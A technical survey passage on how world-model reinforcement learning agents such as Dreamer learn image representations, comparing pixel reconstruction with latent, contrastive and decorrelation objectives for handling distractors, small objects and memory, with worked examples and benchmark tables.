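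They first analysed a simplified agent with a fixed policy and n states. P is the n by n matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another. The encoder Φ gives each state k numbers, with k smaller than n, and the other networks are also matrices. F predicts the next latent state, and Ψ decodes it into an observation. Up to a constant factor, the two losses are

Observation prediction: ‖ΦFΨ − P‖²

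Latent prediction: ‖ΦF − PΦ‖²

Observation prediction requires k features that approximate the whole matrix P as closely as possible. These are the k leading singular vectors of P, the patterns that account for most of the matrix. Latent prediction only requires the features to predict their own next values, which any set of eigenvectors of P can do because P only rescales them.

Suppose a lever is up or down and a lamp in the background is on or off. At each step the lever stays as it is with probability 0.75 and the lamp with probability 0.95. Only the lever affects the reward. The transition matrix over the four states has four eigenvectors.

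| What the eigenvector tracks | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same value in every state) | 1 |
| The lamp | 0.9 |
| The lever | 0.5 |
| Whether the lever and the lamp match | 0.45 |

An encoder with room for two features needs the constant and the lever to represent the value of each state. In this example, the error of observation prediction is the sum of the squared eigenvalues that the encoder leaves out. The error is 0.5² + 0.45², about 0.45, if the encoder keeps the constant and the lamp, and 0.9² + 0.45², about 1.01, if it keeps the constant and the lever. Observation prediction therefore pushes the encoder towards the lamp, while the reinforcement learning loss pushes it towards the lever.

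Latent prediction has zero loss for either pair, so it doesn't conflict with the reinforcement learning loss if that loss selects the lever, and it can therefore be the better auxiliary objective. Voelcker and colleagues prove that the combined loss has a solution with no error in the values, but they don't prove that training will find it. With observation prediction, no solution of the combined loss gives the best possible values if the leading singular vectors leave out what the reward depends on.

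Without a reinforcement learning loss, latent prediction also drifts towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which correspond to the lamp in this example. Eigenvectors generally differ from singular vectors, which are the best choice when nothing is known about the reward, so observation prediction should give better features when it alone trains the encoder.

Voelcker and colleagues tested these predictions with DQN on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 seeds each. As an auxiliary to the reinforcement learning loss, latent prediction did better than observation prediction in three of the five games. When they trained the encoder only on the prediction loss, observation prediction was clearly better, and latent prediction learned nothing useful in several games. In Seaquest, the game with the rarest rewards, observation prediction did much better alone than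 with the reinforcement learning loss, contrary to the usual advice to combine losses.

The theory predicted that latent prediction would have its largest advantage when the observations contained distractions, but adding random noise gave it only a small advantage in some games. When the researchers then added two copies of another game, Freeway, played by random actions, no objective had a clear advantage, and in several cases the agents stopped learning. These observations are small grids rather than camera images, but the result fits Misra and colleagues' finding that structured movement also causes objectives without a pixel target to fail.

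### Splitting the model in two

Some researchers keep the pixel loss but give the irrelevant parts of the image somewhere else to go. Fu and colleagues' method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), trains two world models side by side, a task model and a distractor model. Each draws its own version of the image, and a learned mask M combines them pixel by pixel:

image = M × (task image) + (1 − M) × (distractor image)

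The task model must also predict the reward. The distractor model is trained to make its latent state useless for predicting the reward, while a separate network is trained to predict the reward from that state. The distractor model could meet this objective by storing nothing, so it must also reconstruct the whole image by itself. The policy learns only from the task model.

In a test where the agent moves a blue block among similar blocks, Dreamer often mistook a yellow distractor for the target, while TIA's task model isolated the target and the goal. TIA's advantage over the other agents grew with the number of distractors. TIA also beat Dreamer on control tasks with driving videos in the background.

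TIA needs a reward informative enough to separate the two models. Early in training, when rewards tend to be rare and noisy, the distractor model can end up modeling the whole image, leaving nothing for the task model. If the distractor model models nothing instead, TIA becomes ordinary Dreamer. Two loss weights control this balance, and on the control tasks Fu and colleagues had to choose them separately for each environment.

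Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, point out that it is useful to distinguish things by whether the agent can control them, as well as by whether they are relevant to reward. They describe a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight.

| | Affects the sunlight in the room | Doesn't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The person can influence it | Curtain | Bird that the curtain frightens away |
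| The person can't influence it | Weather | Plane in the distance |

Only the curtain matters for choosing an action. The weather changes how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is the best choice in any weather. The method divides the latent state into three parts. The first is for things the agent can influence that affect the reward, such as the curtain, the second is for things the agent can't influence, and the third is for things that don't affect the reward. The loss penalizes information in the first part more than in the other two, so the model stores there only what it can't place elsewhere.

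This method assumes that the world divides in this way. An uncontrollable variable is safe to ignore only if it does not affect the controllable part and affects the reward, if at all, only by adding to it. The weather in the example meets this condition, but the wind in a sailing task does not.

The method in *Denoised MDPs* (2022) can remove some distractions that TIA can't. TIA separates the image pixel by pixel, so it can't remove the effects of a shaky camera, which moves the robot and the background together. According to the paper's project page, TIA removed none of the noise in a simulated robot desk environment, while the newer method correctly identified all of it.

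### Choosing which pixels count

A simpler fix is to change the decoder's target, as Segmentation Dreamer does by reconstructing masked images. When Kim, Lanier and colleagues put driving videos in the background of six control tasks, ordinary Dreamer failed on all of them. Segmentation Dreamer was the only agent in their comparison to solve the cartpole task with rare rewards and a moving background.

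The method requires someone to mark the relevant objects in some images. The researchers used one to ten labelled examples per task to adapt pretrained segmentation models. Because these models sometimes miss part of the robot, the agent also learns to predict the mask. The image loss ignores any pixel that the agent's prediction includes but the segmentation model left out. This raised the score on cheetah run from 486 to 619.

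Choosing the wrong objects for the masks is harder to correct. On cheetah run, even exact masks gave a lower score than Dreamer achieved without distractions. The masks included the cheetah's body but not the ground, and the ground probably matters for predicting how the feet make contact.

*Policy-shaped prediction* (PSP) uses the agent's policy, rather than a person, to weight the pixels in DreamerV3's reconstruction loss. It calculates how much a small change in each pixel would change the policy's action, averages the result over each object found by a pretrained segmentation model, and scales these averages to a mean of 1 to get the weights. Every pixel also keeps a small uniform weight, so a bad early policy can't make the model ignore most of the scene.

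If the robot covers 5% of the image and only its pixels affect the action, each robot pixel gets a weight of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1, or 18.1, while each background pixel gets 0.1. The ratio is 181. In the earlier two-variable example, a ratio above 9 was enough to make reconstruction keep the task variable.

Another component of PSP targets distractions that the agent itself causes, such as its shadow. It discourages the encoder from extracting the previous action from the image, since the world model already receives that action directly. The test of this component used complex backgrounds of 256 randomly coloured squares, which were fully predictable but useless for the task. The agent's last action and the time in the episode determined which of 2,500 backgrounds appeared.

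The table compares the agents' scores on the two tasks, with three runs each.

| Task and background | DrQ-v2 | DreamerV3 | TIA | Denoised MDP | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run, plain | 736 | 521 | 774 | 763 | 712 |
| Cheetah run, driving videos | 364 | 244 | 549 | 397 | 409 |
| Cheetah run, determined by action and time | 565 | 158 | 200 | 7 | 383 |
| Hopper stand, plain | 753 | 867 | 298 | 898 | 866 |
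| Hopper stand, driving videos | 781 | 174 | 201 | 13 | 418 |
| Hopper stand, determined by action and time | 210 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 129 |

TIA, Denoised MDP and PSP each helped on cheetah run with driving videos, but TIA and Denoised MDP did not help on hopper stand. PSP was the most consistent of the three, though DrQ-v2, which has no decoder, beat it in four of the six rows. On hopper stand with backgrounds that responded to actions, only one of PSP's three runs succeeded.

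The result for Denoised MDP is less surprising because the researchers tested a version that removes only what the agent can't control, and these backgrounds depend on the agent's actions. Wang, Du and colleagues also describe a version that removes controllable things with no effect on reward, like the bird, but the researchers didn't test it here.

### Which failures come from the pixels

*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that clearly comes from pixel reconstruction. In its test, an object appears in front of random video frames. Actions change the object's colour, shape and size, but its position changes at random at every step and is useless for predicting the future. The researchers trained DreamerV3 without rewards, then trained small networks to read each attribute from its latent state. These networks could recover the position almost exactly, but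 information about the object's shape, which does matter for prediction, disappeared when DreamerV3 simulated 15 steps without new images.

DreamerV3's loss penalises the model for storing unpredictable information, but here the penalty was too weak to outweigh the image reconstruction term. A model trained to predict the next image gains nothing from storing a position that will change at random, which fits Misra and colleagues' results with the randomly redrawn diamonds.

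Pixel losses also favour large objects over small ones, at least when they use squared error. Masks and pixel weights address this directly, which helps explain why Segmentation Dreamer can recover nearly all of the lost performance with the right mask.

Persistent movement causes trouble for a wider range of objectives, because anything that continues from one frame to the next helps to predict the future. The contrastive loss does not involve generating images, yet it did worse than pixel prediction with the moving diamonds. StarWM, which uses action prediction and a contrastive loss to choose which regions the decoder must reconstruct, has a similar limit. It did best of the agents compared when the background frames were random, but with continuous video it needed an added reward prediction loss to match the agents without decoders.

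Recorded actions remove much of the ambiguity, with or without a decoder. *CF-JEPA* (2026) has no decoder and plans only with the part of its latent state that the agent can control. But what the agent can control isn't always what is relevant to its task. An encoder trained only to recognise actions could store the coloured backgrounds in the PSP test, because they reveal the last action. It might also discard a traffic light, which a driver can't control but has to obey. Identifying what is relevant requires information about the task, from the reward or from a person, and removing the decoder doesn't supply it.

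## Whether world models can do without a pixel decoder

The most direct way to test whether an agent needs a pixel decoder is to remove the decoder and keep everything else. Dreamer suits this test because its decoder is used only to train the encoder. Hafner and colleagues, and later Hauri and Zenke, showed that Dreamer learns very little if nothing replaces the decoder's image loss. Four papers from 2026 describe agents that keep the rest of Dreamer's design but train the encoder with a different loss.

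### Preventing collapse without pixels

Whatever replaces the pixel decoder has to stop the encoder from collapsing, because Dreamer's KL term favours a constant latent state. Researchers mostly use four kinds of safeguard, and the table shows how strongly each penalises a completely collapsed encoder.

| Safeguard | Task for the network | Loss when the latent state is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and value prediction | Predict the next reward and the return that follows | The variance of the rewards and returns |
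| Contrastive pairs | Pick the real image out of N candidates | ln N, or 2.77 for 16 candidates |
| Decorrelated features | Match D numbers computed from the image, none of which may repeat another | D, or 100 for 100 numbers |
| Stopped gradients or a slow target network | Predict a latent state that the loss treats as fixed | The lowest possible |

MuZero, an agent that learned Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model, relies on the first safeguard. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) groups it with TD-MPC2 because both shape their latent states to predict rewards and values and to support planning. This safeguard is weak when rewards are rare. If the agent earns a reward of 1 once in 1,000 steps, a network that always predicts 0.001 has an average squared error of about 0.001. TD-MPC2 therefore also predicts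 its next latent state, and it uses randomly shifted images.

Contrastive losses penalise collapse much more heavily, but Hauri and Zenke point out that they often need large batches to supply enough wrong candidates.

The last safeguard is the least obvious because a collapsed encoder still has zero prediction error; the safeguard changes how the encoder learns. Suppose the encoder outputs z = wx, where x has variance 1 and its next value is 0.9x plus independent noise. A predictor estimates the next latent state as gz. With the best value, g = 0.9, the expected squared error is 0.19w². If training adjusted the encoder through both the prediction and the target, it would shrink w to zero.

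If training treats the target as fixed, the derivative of the error with respect to w is 2gw(g − 0.9). This is zero when g = 0.9, so training does not shrink the encoder. If the predictor is still at g = 1, the derivative is 0.2w, and training does shrink it. The method is therefore safe only while the predictor stays close to its best setting, which is why Hauri and Zenke train their predictor at a higher learning rate than the encoder.

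Other agents take the target from a slow copy of the encoder, whose weights ξ follow the encoder's weights θ:

ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.99, the copy's old weights still have a coefficient of about 0.37 after 100 updates, so the target changes slowly and the predictor has time to adapt.

A newer approach constrains the distribution of latent states. LeWorldModel (2026) is trained with only two losses, one for predicting the next latent state and one that keeps the latent states close to a Gaussian distribution. But Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, notes that LeWorldModel was tested on only four tasks, all with still backgrounds.

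### Dreamer-CDP on Crafter

Crafter was the benchmark on which decoder-free versions of Dreamer had clearly fallen behind. Hauri and Zenke suspect the earlier versions failed because they were trained to predict Dreamer's discrete, randomly sampled latent variables.

Their agent, Dreamer-CDP, predicts a smoother target, the embedding, which is a vector of continuous numbers that the encoder computes from the image. Dreamer computes its discrete latent state from this embedding and its memory. An extra network predicts the next embedding from the memory. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings, so it is lowest when the two vectors point in the same direction. No gradient flows through the actual embedding.

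The table gives means and standard deviations. Hauri and Zenke used seven random seeds and a million steps of play per run. They took the scores for DreamerV3 and DreamerPro from earlier papers.

| Agent | What replaces the image loss | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Nothing (keeps its decoder) | 14.5 ± 1.6% | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| DreamerPro | Predicting which cluster two views of an image belong to | 4.7 ± 0.5% | – |
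| MuDreamer | Predicting the last action and the value | 7.3 ± 2.6% | 5.6 ± 1.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP | Predicting the next embedding | 16.2 ± 2.1% | 9.8 ± 0.4 |

The Crafter scores of Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 do not differ significantly (p = 0.10), but DreamerV3 earns more total reward. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements. Reaching a new achievement in 1% of episodes increases the score more than raising the success rate on another from 90% to 100%. Dreamer-CDP may therefore reach more of the rare achievements despite earning less total reward. DreamerV3 scores 19.4% with a better way of choosing which past experience to learn from, so Dreamer-CDP has matched only the standard version.

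Hauri and Zenke also tested which parts of the new agent matter. When they stopped reward prediction from training the encoder, the score fell only to 12.7%. An encoder trained without rewards or image reconstruction therefore came close to DreamerV3's result. When they removed Dreamer's KL terms, the score fell to 6.3%, so embedding prediction isn't enough on its own.

MuDreamer's results show the risk of judging these agents on one benchmark. It performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite, and better with natural video backgrounds, but scored half as much as Dreamer on Crafter. Hauri and Zenke attribute the low score to actions providing a comparatively weak training signal in Crafter, though this is their interpretation.

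### R2-Dreamer and tiny objects

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, use decorrelated features, an idea from an earlier method for learning from photographs called Barlow Twins. At each step, a linear layer turns Dreamer's latent state into a vector of the same length as the image embedding. The researchers then calculate the correlation Cᵢⱼ between number i of this vector and number j of the embedding, over all the images in a batch. The loss is

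L = Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σ Cᵢⱼ²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j, and α is 0.0005.

The first sum trains the latent state to match the embedding. The second penalizes repeated information within the vector. If the embedding has 100 numbers that are all copies of the same feature, every correlation can be 1, which makes the first sum zero, but the 9,900 pairs in the second sum add 4.95 to the loss. The loss reaches zero only when every number correlates perfectly with its partner and not at all with the others.

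Morihira and colleagues compared R2-Dreamer with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, DreamerPro and DrQ-v2, using five seeds per task. Its average performance was competitive with theirs on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and 50 tasks from Meta-World, in which a robot arm handles objects. On one graphics card, R2-Dreamer took 4.4 hours to run a million steps of walker walk. This was 1.59 times as fast as the team's own reproduction of DreamerV3, which took 7.0 hours, and 1.5 times as fast as the official version, which took 6.6. DreamerPro, which also has no decoder, took 10.4 hours, so an agent without a decoder isn't necessarily faster.

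R2-Dreamer made its largest gains on a new benchmark of five tasks, which Morihira and colleagues designed around small objects. They shrank the ball in the cup task to a twelfth of its normal size, the pole on the cart to a twentieth of its width and the target in the reacher task to a third of its size. R2-Dreamer did much better than all the other agents on these tasks.

Leaving out a target a third as wide adds only a ninth as much to the squared error. R2-Dreamer rescales every number in the embedding to the same variance before it calculates the correlations, so a number that tracks a tiny target can count as much as one that tracks the whole arm. But DrQ-v2 also did badly, and it has no decoder, so a decoder isn't the only possible reason an agent misses small objects.

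Image augmentation may also make it harder for world models without a pixel decoder to handle tiny objects. Adding random shifts to R2-Dreamer made little difference on the standard control tasks but significantly reduced its scores on the tasks with tiny objects. But DreamerPro needs these shifts. When Morihira and colleagues removed them, its performance fell almost to the level of a Dreamer with no image objective.

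These results don't show that R2-Dreamer ignores irrelevant details, because all the backgrounds were static. Morihira and colleagues leave moving backgrounds for future work, although they expect the agent to handle them. There is some reason to doubt this, since the loss trains the latent state to match an embedding of the whole image, and a moving background could easily supply many of the uncorrelated features the loss favours.

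### NE-Dreamer and memory

R2-Dreamer's correlation loss compares the latent state with the image the agent has just received, so it doesn't directly train the agent to remember things that are no longer visible. Bredis and colleagues' NE-Dreamer uses almost the same loss, but with the embedding of the next image as the target. A small transformer, a network that processes whole sequences, predicts this embedding from the latent states and actions so far.

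NE-Dreamer was tested on four navigation tasks from DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments where the agent has to remember the layout of rooms. Each world model had 12 million parameters and learned from 50 million steps, with five seeds per task. NE-Dreamer did substantially better than DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro. On the 20 control tasks, where most agents already do well, it matched them after a million steps.

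Two ablations explain much of the gain. Performance collapsed on all four navigation tasks when the transformer was removed. Nearly all of the improvement also disappeared when the transformer was kept but the target was the current embedding. So the network has to use past inputs and predict future embeddings.

This makes the comparison with DreamerV3 harder to interpret. DreamerV3 reconstructs the current image, so NE-Dreamer changes both the kind of target and its time step. Since much of NE-Dreamer's gain comes from shifting the target to the next step, some of its advantage over DreamerV3 may come from prediction rather than from removing the pixel decoder. A cleaner test would give Dreamer the same transformer and train it to predict the next image.

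Bredis and colleagues chose tasks where long-term structure matters more than fine visual detail. They leave open whether their loss can match reconstruction on tasks where that detail matters.

### Contrastive World Models and moving backgrounds

With an ideal decoder, the encoder can improve Dreamer's reconstruction term only by increasing the information that the latent state shares with the image. Li replaced this term with a contrastive loss, which estimates a lower bound on that information without a decoder. But if the target is the current image, the ideal latent state is the same as for reconstruction, including the irrelevant details. Li therefore used a future image as the target. The network has to identify the real future image among others in the batch, given the latent state and the sequence of actions in between. It compares each small patch of the image's embedding separately.

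Li compared the method with Dreamer and with an agent that predicts the output of a slow copy of its encoder. All three learned their policies the same way and trained for a million steps on finger spin, cheetah run and walker walk, with three seeds.

| Background | Contrastive agent compared with Dreamer | Agent with a slow target network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | About equal in the end | About equal in the end |
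| Moving coloured balls | Equal or better on two of the three tasks, most clearly on cheetah run | Stayed near its starting performance |
| Colour video of real scenes | Much better on all three tasks | Levelled off early, close to random play |

These results seem to conflict with those of Misra and colleagues, whose contrastive loss failed completely when coloured diamonds moved across the image. This could be because Misra and colleagues trained an encoder on video without actions and then froze it, while Li's encoder also learned from actions and rewards and kept learning as the agent improved. Li suggests that comparing patches helps because the distractions don't consistently predict what each part of the image will show. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

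The failure of the slow target network shows that a safeguard against collapse doesn't also keep out distractions. Li suspects that the network met its prediction objective by tracking the moving background. The evidence is limited to an older version of Dreamer, three tasks and three seeds.

### Adding pixel prediction back

An agent can also use both kinds of target. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent, OG-SPR, to predict its latent states over the next five steps and the next image. OG-SPR uses these predictions only to train its encoder. It doesn't plan or practise in its learned model, so it isn't a world-model agent.

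They tested it on 28 control tasks with 500,000 steps and five seeds, and then removed one part at a time. The last two columns divide each task's score by that of DrQ-v2, after subtracting the score of random play from both.

| Version | Mean score | Mean relative to DrQ-v2 | Interquartile mean relative to DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 626 | 5.05 | 1.61 |
| No prediction of the next image | 615 | 4.29 | 1.63 |
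| No latent prediction | 608 | 2.62 | 1.26 |
| No short-term value prediction | 613 | 4.60 | 1.59 |
| No adapters | 597 | 3.73 | 1.39 |

Removing image prediction lowered the score by 11 points, or less than 2%. It lowered the mean score relative to DrQ-v2 by 15%, but a few very hard tasks strongly influence this number. On humanoid walk, for example, DrQ-v2 scored 2 out of 1,000 and the full agent scored 15, which counts as a large relative gain even though neither agent could walk. The interquartile mean, which leaves out such extremes, was slightly higher without image prediction. Image prediction may therefore help on the hardest tasks, but these results are weak evidence that agents need it in general.

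Removing latent prediction hurt performance more on every measure. The agent also has adapters, two linear layers that keep the latent prediction loss from acting directly on the features that the other losses use. Removing them lowered the mean score more than removing either prediction loss, which suggests that the two objectives can interfere with each other. Relative to DrQ-v2, though, the agent without adapters still did better than the one without latent prediction.

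Liu and colleagues also froze the trained networks and tested how well linear predictors could recover the robot's true state from them. Latent prediction generally gave better estimates of the current state, while image prediction gave better estimates of the next one. This supports their view that networks learn different things from the two objectives, even if combining them raises scores only slightly. On Atari 100k, the combination wasn't clearly better. OG-SPR had a lower mean score than MR.Q, which predicts latent states but not images (0.81 compared with 0.90). Its interquartile mean was slightly higher (0.42 compared with 0.40).

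Latent prediction doesn't always help either. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer et al., 2025) introduced REPPO, an agent for simulated robots that learns only from its most recent experience. An auxiliary loss trains it to predict the next latent state. This loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. On average it had little effect when the agent collected 131,072 steps before each round of updates, but it mattered more with only 32,768.

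Voelcker and colleagues suggest that the loss helps the network retain information when rewards provide little, and interferes with learning when rewards are already informative. REPPO's main networks use linear layers rather than the convolutional layers usual for images, so this isn't a test of pixel targets. But it suggests an objective that replaces the decoder may need adjusting from task to task.

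### What removing the decoder costs

A decoder lets researchers see what the model has stored, but they can get most of this benefit by training a separate decoder afterwards, without letting its errors change the encoder. Bredis and colleagues did this for NE-Dreamer, R2-Dreamer and Dreamer. Important objects stayed in place over time in NE-Dreamer's images, but appeared in one frame and faded in the next in the images from the other two agents. Dreamer's encoder had learned by reconstruction, so a built-in decoder doesn't guarantee that the latent state keeps the important information. When an object is missing from the images of a decoder added later, the latent state may have lost it or the decoder may have failed to reconstruct it.

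Removing the decoder can also make an agent depend on something else. MuZero and TD-MPC2 need informative rewards, MuDreamer needs actions with visible effects, and DreamerPro needs image shifts that may hide a small object. Dreamer-CDP and R2-Dreamer avoid most of these dependencies, but they were always tested with a task reward. One argument for keeping pixels is that the agent may later face tasks that nobody has specified yet, so a fairer test would train the model before the agent knows its task.

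Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They had agents explore for rewards that the agents calculated themselves, such as a reward for reaching events that their model predicted badly. They tried 24 such rewards with three ways of training the world model: DreamerV3's reconstruction, NE-Dreamer's next-embedding prediction and R2-Dreamer's feature decorrelation. During exploration, task rewards trained only a separate reward predictor and a policy that practised inside the world model, and didn't change the world model itself.

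Reconstruction generally gave the best results when the agent had no further practice on the task. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, agents learned from images for 5 million steps. Curiosity and seeking rarely visited states both worked best with reconstruction, and the best agent reached 51% of the return of an agent trained on the task. When agents learned a set of distinct skills, the two decoder-free methods did better than reconstruction.

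Keller and colleagues also had agents explore the walker stand environment for a million steps and then tested them on standing, walking and running. With camera images, reconstruction again worked particularly well. With joint readings instead of images, R2-Dreamer transferred strongly to the new tasks.

This is the most direct evidence that a decoder helps with tasks the agent hasn't seen, and is consistent with the results on Crafter. Dreamer-CDP matched reconstruction when the agent was learning a known task, whereas here the model had to be useful before the task was known. But the three methods differ in their extra networks and loss weights, and Dreamer-CDP wasn't among them. Decoder-free agents were competitive once they could practise the new task and keep training the world model on it, for 200,000 steps on walker run or 500,000 on Craftax.
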